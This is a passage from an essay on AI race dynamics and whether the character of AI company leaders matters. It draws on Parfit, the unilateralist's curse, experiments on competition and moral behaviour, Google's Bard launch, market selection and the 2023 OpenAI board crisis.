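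Parfit thinks we should revise ordinary morality where it defeats itself, so that each person stops giving priority to their own people when enough others will do the same. "Enough" is the smallest number *k* at which those who join in do better for their own people than if nobody had. In Alexander's fish-farm example, where a filter costs $300, *k* is 301. With 301 filters running, a farmer who pays for one earns $1, compared with nothing if nobody ran one. He would earn $299 more by switching his off. Parfit's revision requires him to keep it running, but his duty to feed his own family doesn't. A company deciding whether to join a pause would also have to estimate *k*, which, judging by the race models, depends on how far behind the companies outside the pause are.

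One objection to Parfit is that abandoning your own child is wrong even if more children would live. He replies that this assumes the unrevised morality is correct, which is the point in dispute. Another objection is that he tacitly assumes that only total results matter. But his argument doesn't rely on a total, because in his examples each parent's own children do worse, which matters by that parent's own standard.

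A harder objection is that morality guides each person's actions and was never meant as a plan for a group. A believer in pure self-interest can make the same defence, since the prisoner's dilemma shows only that self-interest works badly when everyone follows it. Parfit concedes that his answer depends on what morality is. If it answers the question "How should we all act?", as he thinks it does on Kantian views and those that base morality on agreement, it can't be collectively self-defeating. For people who hold other views, he adds a practical reply: if the parents could talk, then under ordinary morality they should promise jointly to save the greater number, because that would be best for their own children. AI leaders can talk, so the objection gives them little excuse for not trying to reach an agreement.

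Parfit was also wary of applying the prisoner's dilemma too widely. He accepted that secret weapons research by the United States and the Soviet Union might have been one, but doubted that building and deploying the weapons was, because each side could see what the other was doing and respond. Similarly, AI companies can partly conceal training, but everyone can see their releases.

### Would perfect people need a government?

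In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), the philosopher Gregory Kavka disputed James Madison's claim that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Morally perfect people can still have limited knowledge and sincerely disagree about the facts or about what morality requires. If each acts on conscience, they may work against each other, and a conscientious person finds it harder to give way when more seems to be at stake. Kavka thought they would need a common authority with the power to settle such disputes and enforce its decisions.

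Philosophers who defend anarchy as an ideal reply that a state is needed only where people are morally defective. They argue that morally perfect people would recognise each other's good faith, share what they know, and accept a fair way of settling the matter without being forced. This is reasonable for morally perfect people, although it seems to assume that they are good at recognising one another. AI leaders can't reliably recognise good faith in each other, and a law with inspections and penalties would make it less important that they do.

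Kavka's argument doesn't show that any existing government can do the job. Officials can disagree about AI as sincerely as founders do, and no authority governs both the United States and China.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement among good people can also cause harm when they aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who each have the power to take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each acts on their own estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, one person's overestimate is enough to make it happen. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits on his Australian land in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but only one person had to think that a few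 rabbits "could do little harm".

Suppose five well-meaning developers are each considering a step that is in fact dangerous, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one takes the step is 67%. With the same error rate, it is 36% for two developers and 89% for ten. If each of *N* developers errs with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

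The result depends heavily on who gets to decide. The next table assumes that developers also misjudge safe steps 20% of the time.

| Rule | A dangerous step goes ahead | A safe step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may act | 67% | 0.03% |
| One named developer decides for all | 20% | 20% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, where a single developer can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same problem. If a slowdown needs everyone's consent, one developer who sincerely thinks it is a mistake can block it.

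Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They can do this by sharing evidence, although people often still disagree after seeing all of it. They can also accept a group decision they think is wrong, which the earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

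Another method works without any communication. Suppose that half of such steps are safe. A developer that judges one safe would be right 80% of the time if it had only its own judgement to go on. But its decision matters only when the other four are holding back. If they are doing so because they judged the step dangerous, the chance that it is safe falls to 1 in 65. A developer that keeps this in mind should need much stronger evidence before it goes first. (In a real race it would also have to consider that its rivals might be holding back because their products aren't ready.)

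The 67% figure applies if the developers make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone takes the dangerous step would fall to 20%. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 44%. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests.

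Shared mistakes make it less likely that at least one developer will take a dangerous step, but they also weaken remedies such as majority voting. If five developers each wrongly approve a dangerous step 20% of the time, a majority vote lets it through 6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 20% of the time when they all trust the same flawed test. Whatever makes developers err together may also make each of them err more often. If commercial pressure led all five to approve dangerous steps together 70% of the time, the risk would be higher than with five independent developers, at least one of whom would approve such a step 67% of the time.

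The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without society's consent have done more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea. It is a weaker reason when a step could cause irreversible catastrophe, because a record of mostly good results provides little evidence about rare disasters and can't include one that killed everyone.

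The model also assumes that a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, but the founders of the AI companies thought it mattered who built AI.

### Why the founders started three companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". His email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. OpenAI launched that December. Musk distrusted Google even more. In 2016 he wrote that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

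Distrust soon spread inside OpenAI. In 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit structure, cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk about who would control it. In the letter, published in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AGI to create a dictatorship, but warned that Musk's preferred structure would let Musk himself become a dictator. Musk said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they told him the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported. By OpenAI's account, Musk left saying that Google needed a relevant competitor.

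Anthropic came out of a similar break, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. They had become convinced that AI would keep improving as developers spent more on computing power and data, and that this made careful development more important. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said they didn't feel OpenAI's leadership was "taking these things seriously".

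Musk then started xAI in 2023. That April he told Fox News that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough. He said he would build a rival.

People with roughly these beliefs would rate a rival's lead at 4 and their own at 10. Each new company also added a competitor, which gave the existing companies another reason to hurry and the next group of worried people another company to distrust.

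The founders could fairly reply that they were preventing something worse than a race. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI", according to Internal Tech Emails (2026). If one company's control of AGI is the worst result, starting OpenAI may have been right even though it sped up the race. The founders would have been trapped only if they preferred an available alternative, such as a joint project among the leading laboratories, and mutual distrust prevented it.

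### Ambition presented as principle

On a rival reading, the founders wanted to build the most important technology in the world, along with the money and power it would bring, and safety gave them a respectable reason. The same documents offer some support for this. Altman's 2015 email proposed "startup-like compensation" for the nonprofit's staff. His co-founders Brockman and Sutskever had seen far more of him than any outside critic, and in 2017 they asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported.

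In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small language model that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He wrote that one advantage was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026, from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI). This looks like ordinary business strategy, but someone who thought more laboratories meant more danger might also want fewer of them.

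Musk's record is open to the same suspicion. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* claims that he agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017 and that talks ended when the others refused to give him full control. His lawsuit later accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reported that, after he lost, OpenAI's lawyer called the case a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

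In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted that finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle who was right about motives. Michigan Public (2026) noted that it left open whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission.

Less is on record about Anthropic's founders, because no lawsuit has exposed their early emails to the same extent. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing". In his answer, Amodei cited the decision to hold back the first version of Claude, Anthropic's model, for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. He said that they hadn't been sure the model was safe or that they wanted to start a race, and that the delay had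 real commercial consequences. A costly act is better evidence than a statement, but Amodei is the source for both the motive and the cost, and he benefits from this account.

The founders' private letters are probably better evidence of their sincerity than anything they said in public, since they wrote the letters years before the lawsuit. But the letters aren't neutral, because Altman was writing to a rich man who already feared Google and whose support he wanted, and both sides in the lawsuit chose which passages to publicise.

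Mixed motives seem more likely than purely good or purely selfish ones. It is hard to tell a founder who wants control from one who sincerely believes that nobody else is safe enough to have it, because both will start a company and refuse to share power. Good evidence that a rival is careful should give the sincere founder a reason to slow down, while the ambitious one would look for a new reason to keep racing.

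## How competitive pressure changes what people do

Whatever the founders' motives were, their companies now put pressure on each other. According to the third premise, competition changes or replaces the people who would slow down. If it changes them, someone who would be careful in a calmer industry cuts corners in a race, and giving another decent person the same job would solve little. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on students and online volunteers. Experimenters can vary the pressure and keep everything else the same, but they can't create stakes anything like those at an AI company.

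### An AI race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the researchers behind the evolutionary race model, ran the experiment closest to the real AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of strangers played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

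The winner got 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned a few points in every round:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which could wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, someone who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

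In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, each player gets 59 points if both always choose safe. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback and averages about 99 points, while the other gets 8.6. If both choose unsafe every time, each averages about 7.

The analysis covered 338 people, who chose unsafe development about 58% of the time. The rate was 56% with both the 60% and 90% maximums, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that players would be more careful with the higher one. It was 64% with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later. Contrary to their other prediction, a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured by asking everyone to pick one of six gambles, did not help explain unsafe choices.

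The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just done so (1.8 to 2.4 times, depending on the statistical model). For a player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing unsafe, doubling the odds raises the chance to about two in three.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. But for players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again.

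Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Every player had a rival, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved alone. Players who chose the unsafe option also risked only their own £2, which few people would call wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence that people react to what a competitor does, but not that competition makes them act against their conscience.

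The players are imperfect stand-ins for executives. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South Africans recruited through an online platform. Executives are under far more pressure because they compete for billions and have staff and investors depending on them. But they can also talk to their rivals, take advice, and spend weeks on a decision that the public will judge them for. People who reach the top of a competitive industry may also be unusually keen to win. Experiments like this can show which kinds of pressure affect ordinary people, but the size of the effect could be very different for executives.

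### Seminarians in a hurry

Pressure can also affect how people treat someone who may need their help. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in a nearby building. Some had to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after a priest has passed him by, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late, that people were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

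Of the students with time to spare, 63% (5 of 8) offered some kind of help, compared with 45% (10 of 22) of those who were due straight away and 10% (1 of 10) of those who were late. The groups were small, so these percentages are very rough. The students' scores on questionnaires about their religious outlook didn't predict who would help.

Students assigned to give a talk on the Good Samaritan helped the man more often (53%) than those assigned to talk about jobs (29%), although the experiment is famous for the ones who hurried past him on their way to give the Good Samaritan talk. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a real effect could easily go undetected.

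Darley and Batson concluded from interviews afterwards that some of the hurried students hadn't realized the man might need help until they thought back on it. Others seemed to have decided to walk on, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson attributed this to "conflict, rather than callousness", because each student was hurrying for the sake of someone who depended on him. An executive who releases a model early because staff and investors are counting on it faces a similar conflict. However, an AI company usually has months to notice a problem, rather than the seconds the students had.

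### Markets, mice and repetition

Economists have tested whether markets make people more willing to harm a third party for money. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered participants cash for letting a mouse die. The participants first saw pictures of a mouse and a video of how it would die, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). The mice were real and left over from animal research. Laboratories would have killed them anyway, but the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant spared.

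In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of the people who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

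Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) raised a more damaging objection in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointing out that people deciding alone had chosen once, while those in the market had traded ten times. In their own version, students in Zurich could either take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

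| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41% | 69% |
| **In a market** | 42% | 75% |

Repetition made a large difference. The market made almost none, and the gap between 69% and 75% is not statistically significant.

Part of the rise comes from the method of counting, which treats someone who gave in once in ten rounds the same as someone who always did. If each person's median decision is counted instead, the figure for ten rounds is 57% both alone and in the market. The median is probably a fairer measure of someone's morals, but it isn't always the right measure of danger. An AI company repeatedly decides whether to hold back, and its worst decision matters most if one bad release could do irreversible harm.

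In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) compared people who had repeated their decisions equally often. They still found some moral erosion in a market like Falk and Szech's, and much more when individual traders could no longer prevent harm. Each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so refusing to trade lowered the total harm. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so refusing made no difference if others were willing to trade. In the first market, 16% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cost the charity much more, compared with 83% in the second.

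The participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in both markets, so their standards hadn't fallen. Ziegler and colleagues also formed a group only of people with middling moral preferences, and they behaved just as badly, so a few unscrupulous traders can't explain the result. People traded more when the experimenters led them to expect more trading by others.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that pressure changes how decent people behave. Most participants did something they recognised as inappropriate, apparently because they expected it to happen anyway. The rules of the experiment made that expectation reasonable, but judging how replaceable an AI company is requires separate evidence.

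### Forty-five experiments on one question

The dispute over the mice shows how much can depend on the details of one experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned each of 18,123 online participants to one of the designs, with or without competition. In one design, people got 10p for each puzzle they said they had solved. In the competitive version, they could earn another 70p by reporting more than a rival, which gave them a further reason to lie. In another design, 25 people competed at a computer task for £10 before each decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

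On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. If you picked at random one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time.

The effect also varied widely between designs. In the analysis that treated all the designs alike, seven gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two gave similar evidence that it made behaviour better, and the other 36 were inconclusive. After allowing for chance, the effects had a standard deviation of 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single new experiment could plausibly give any result from −0.48 to +0.31, so one experiment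 is a poor guide to how competition affects behaviour in general.

It isn't clear why the designs differ so much. For AI, the most relevant feature is whether bad behaviour helps people win, since a developer can get ahead by skipping precautions. In 26 of the designs, moral behaviour did affect the chance of winning, but there was no clear sign that the harm was greater in those. That feature, the kind of moral behaviour and whether winners got money together explained only about 6% of the variation between designs. (Huber and colleagues warn that 45 designs are too few to detect many differences of this kind.)

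These figures give little support to the view that competition in general corrupts people. Competition could still have large effects under particular conditions, such as when refusing achieves nothing. The figures also come from people competing online with strangers for small sums, so they may understate what happens between rivals who know each other and have careers at stake.

### What the experiments say about character

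The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew on this kind of research in "Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology" (1999) to argue that people routinely attribute behaviour to character when the situation explains it, and that character in the ordinary sense may not exist. John Doris is more moderate in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that people differ in stable ways but thinks most of their traits are narrow, so someone might be reliably honest about money and still cheat in exams. If he is right, an executive's kindness to staff and generosity to charity are weak evidence of what they will do when a rival is about to release a better model.

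The seminary experiment supports this less than its fame suggests. The correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37, which means hurry accounted for about 14% of the variation in helping. The rest had other sources, which could include character as well as chance. Darley and Batson also watched each student only once, and a man who walked past that day might have stopped on most others. Gopal Sreenivasan argues in "Errors about Errors" (2002) that testing whether people are consistent requires watching the same people in several situations. Better evidence for Doris comes from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who did that with schoolchildren in the 1920s and found that a child who was honest in one situation wasn't especially likely to be honest in the next.

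Defenders of the Aristotelian idea of virtue often reply that virtue is rare, so we should expect most people to fail these tests. This saves the theory, but if few people can resist pressure, the industry can't count on having such leaders to make AI safe. That supports the insufficiency claim but not the irrelevance claim, because the rare leader who does resist might still change what happens.

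They also say that virtue is more than a habit of doing one kind of thing. In "Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character" (2004), Rachana Kamtekar argues that it involves reasoning about what matters most in the circumstances. An experimenter who only counts who stopped will miss that reasoning. This is a reasonable point, especially since Darley and Batson deliberately made it unclear whether the man was ill, drunk or dangerous. But the risk of being a few minutes late for a talk is hardly a good reason not to check on someone who is groaning. If good judgement fails under so little pressure, it is a weak safeguard in a race to build advanced AI.

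Character may matter more when people have time to think. Among the 16 students who helped, those with stricter religious beliefs were more likely to persist with their own plan for helping the man after he said he was all right. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation largely controls the instant decision to stop, while personality shapes the slower decisions about how to help, but a sample of 16 can only hint at this. Deckers, Falk and colleagues found that some people keep to higher moral standards than others, both in markets and alone, but the only trait that specifically counteracted the market's effect was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

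The two sides nearly agree on the importance of choosing situations carefully. Defenders of virtue say that virtue shows in which situations people choose to enter, and Doris advises people to avoid situations in which they are likely to behave badly. A leader could, in a calm moment, limit investors' power over the company or decide not to join a race. By this standard, the AI founders' most revealing decisions may have been their early choices to start rival companies and to take money from people who would expect a return. But they couldn't have known in 2015 how intense the competition would become, and even a wisely chosen situation can change into one that a person would have avoided.

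### Google and the release of Bard

ChatGPT suddenly put Google's leaders under more competitive pressure. Google had already built a capable chatbot, Meena, by 2020 and announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Executives had turned down requests to release the technology to the public, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to The Wall Street Journal's "How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening" (2023).

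Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, answered that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would damage its reputation more than a startup's. CNBC reported the exchange in "Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology" (2022).

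Google soon became less cautious. The New York Times reported in "Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight" (2023) that by January Google was planning to speed up its product reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February. Google opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

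Bloomberg described Google's decision to launch Bard in "Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say" (2023). One employee who tried Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar", and another begged the company not to release it. Reviewers concluded that it wasn't ready, but Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on responsible AI, overruled them. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

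Pichai and Dean held senior posts throughout, so a change of leadership can't explain the change of policy. There is little doubt that Microsoft prompted Google's change by adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Like many of the players in the race experiment, Google's leaders took more risk after a rival had done so.

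It is less clear that they went against their consciences. Dean's stated reason for caution was largely reputation, and a chatbot that answered questions directly also threatened Google's search advertising. Leaders can drop that kind of caution without becoming less moral. Millions of people were also using ChatGPT despite its mistakes, which was new evidence that the public would forgive a flawed chatbot. Someone who changes their mind because of such evidence hasn't simply given in to pressure, although it is suspicious when the evidence favours what the business needs.

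The pressure may also have changed the timing more than the result. In October 2025 Pichai said that Google would probably have released its own chatbot a few months later if ChatGPT had not come first. The company gave up some months of preparation on a product whose errors were mostly embarrassing. Bard is therefore weak evidence of how far the same leaders would compromise on a system they thought could cause a catastrophe.

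## How competition selects people and companies

Google's leaders gave way to a rival's pressure and kept their jobs. The third premise also covers people who don't give way. If careful companies run out of money, or careful people lose their jobs, an industry can become more reckless without anyone in it becoming a worse person. Economists worked out the logic of this process, called selection, long before there were AI companies.

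### Survival without intention

In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian questioned the usual assumption that firms maximise their profits. He argued that nobody who runs a firm knows enough to do that, but that firms that keep losing money close, so those that stay open are the profitable ones, whatever their owners were aiming for. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, the travellers who get far will all be on that road, and an observer could predict this without knowing why any of them chose it.

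Gary Becker took the idea further in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962). Suppose people with $10 each buy a random amount of something that costs $1. They can afford up to ten and buy five on average. If the price doubles, they can afford only five and buy 2.5 on average, so demand falls even though nobody has decided to economise. Firms also face a limit, because they can't keep losing money once their funds run out.

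In AI, this kind of selection would support the irrelevance claim even if nobody gave in to temptation. If only fast developers can pay for the next generation of models, the leading developers will be fast, whether the people running them are greedy, idealistic or confused.

Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to ethics in "Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?" (2004). He argued that competition alone can lead to practices people tend to blame on greed, such as child labour and bribery. Suppose a product costs a careful firm $100 to make and a careless one $90. If competition pushes the price down to $95, the careful firm loses $5 on every sale and eventually has to copy its rival or close. If the price is $120, the careful firm earns $20 per sale while the careless one earns $30, and it can stay careful as long as its owners accept the smaller profit. Shleifer was optimistic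 about the long run because competition makes societies richer and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, but that doesn't help if irreversible harm comes first.

The biologist Garrett Hardin had made a bleaker argument in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). If a society asks people to have fewer children for the common good, those who ignore the appeal will have more children than those who listen, and will pass on their attitude, by upbringing if not by genes. If half of all couples listen and have two children each, the rest have three, and children copy their parents, the conscientious share of the population falls from half to about 12% after five generations. Hardin thought the same would happen wherever a society relied on conscience to protect a shared resource.

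Garrett Hardin's population forecast did badly. Birth rates have fallen across most of the world since 1968, and one reason is that children often don't copy their parents. (Elinor Ostrom also found many communities that protect shared resources with their own rules.) Inheritance is even weaker in the AI industry. A researcher who quits on principle has no influence over who gets the job next, and that person may have read the same arguments and reached the same conclusions. A company loses its conscientious staff for good only if such people stop applying or the company stops hiring them.

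### How well AI fits the theory

Selection works best with many competitors, thin profit margins, and enough time for the losers to fail. Frontier AI has only a handful of competitors. If there were thousands, some would find the right strategy by luck, but with so few, perhaps none will. One leader's unusual policy can also survive for years, and bad luck can ruin a company that did everything right.

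Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a margin of about 10%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A year earlier it had lost $1.8 billion by the same measure, and it is still unprofitable overall. By Alchian's test of realized profit, it should have closed long ago. It survived because investors expected profits later, so competition here selects for the ability to persuade investors.

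A company with that ability can afford precautions that would bankrupt an ordinary firm. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 from its stock-market listing and a private share sale. But it also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). That is about eight times what it raised, or roughly 27 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. The payments are presumably spread over many years and revenue is growing fast, but a company with bills that large can't stop growing for long.

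Inflection, an American AI developer, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Caution doesn't seem to have been the cause, so the case shows only how quickly a well-funded developer can drop out of the race.

The strongest selection may happen before a company reaches the frontier. Only companies that can raise many billions of dollars get there, which rules out founders who refuse to take investors' money. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations weren't enough. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said he expected that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would be skilled at power. He said it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get there. Few people have seen the race from as close as he has, but this is one person's impression.

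### Who does the selecting

Investors can encourage recklessness without asking for it, by putting their money where they expect growth. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). According to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI was hurrying in October 2026 to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, and it told them that growth had accelerated after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model. A developer that holds back a model can't use growth from its launch to attract investors.

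Some investors in AI companies gain from speed both as shareholders and as suppliers. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make or sell chips or computing power. If Anthropic slowed down, their shares in it might lose value, and they might also lose orders.

Customers reward capability and low prices. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI said that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use. Businesses will also pay for models that don't delete their files or leak their data, but they have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers.

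Governments can favour the less restrictive company too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same uses, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute was about how customers may use models and had little to do with how fast anyone builds them, but other developers could see that a refusal might lose them federal customers. Government pressure doesn't always favour speed. Democrats who won seats in November 2026 have promised to restrict data-centre construction, which would slow every developer that needs new computing power.

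### The OpenAI board crisis

The employees of an AI company can also decide who stays in charge, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, including its for-profit arm, and could dismiss the chief executive. Its legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, so it didn't have to put investors first. Its six members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

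On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to house the departing staff, according to court documents described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had feared a mass departure, which would have been bad for both companies. Microsoft estimated that taking on Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported from the trial.

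By Monday, Nadella had announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

The employees had several reasons to sign. The board had removed a popular leader without a proper explanation, and many employees thought the board was destroying the company. They also had money at stake. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that investors had offered to buy staff shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. She had also heard that a venture capital firm helped draft the letter. Nobody knows how many employees would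 have signed if they had owned no shares.

Sutskever himself signed the letter, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his deposition he said he hadn't been worried about losing his own shares. By contrast, when a lawyer warned Toner that she would breach her duties if the company collapsed and she hadn't resigned, she answered that even its destruction might "align with the mission" (Fortune, 2023).

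Sutskever said under oath that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea, though the other directors were more open to it. The merger would have left one fewer company in the race, but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and economist Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on it. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think the challenge was safety. Taylor pointed out that the old board had formally appointed the new one.

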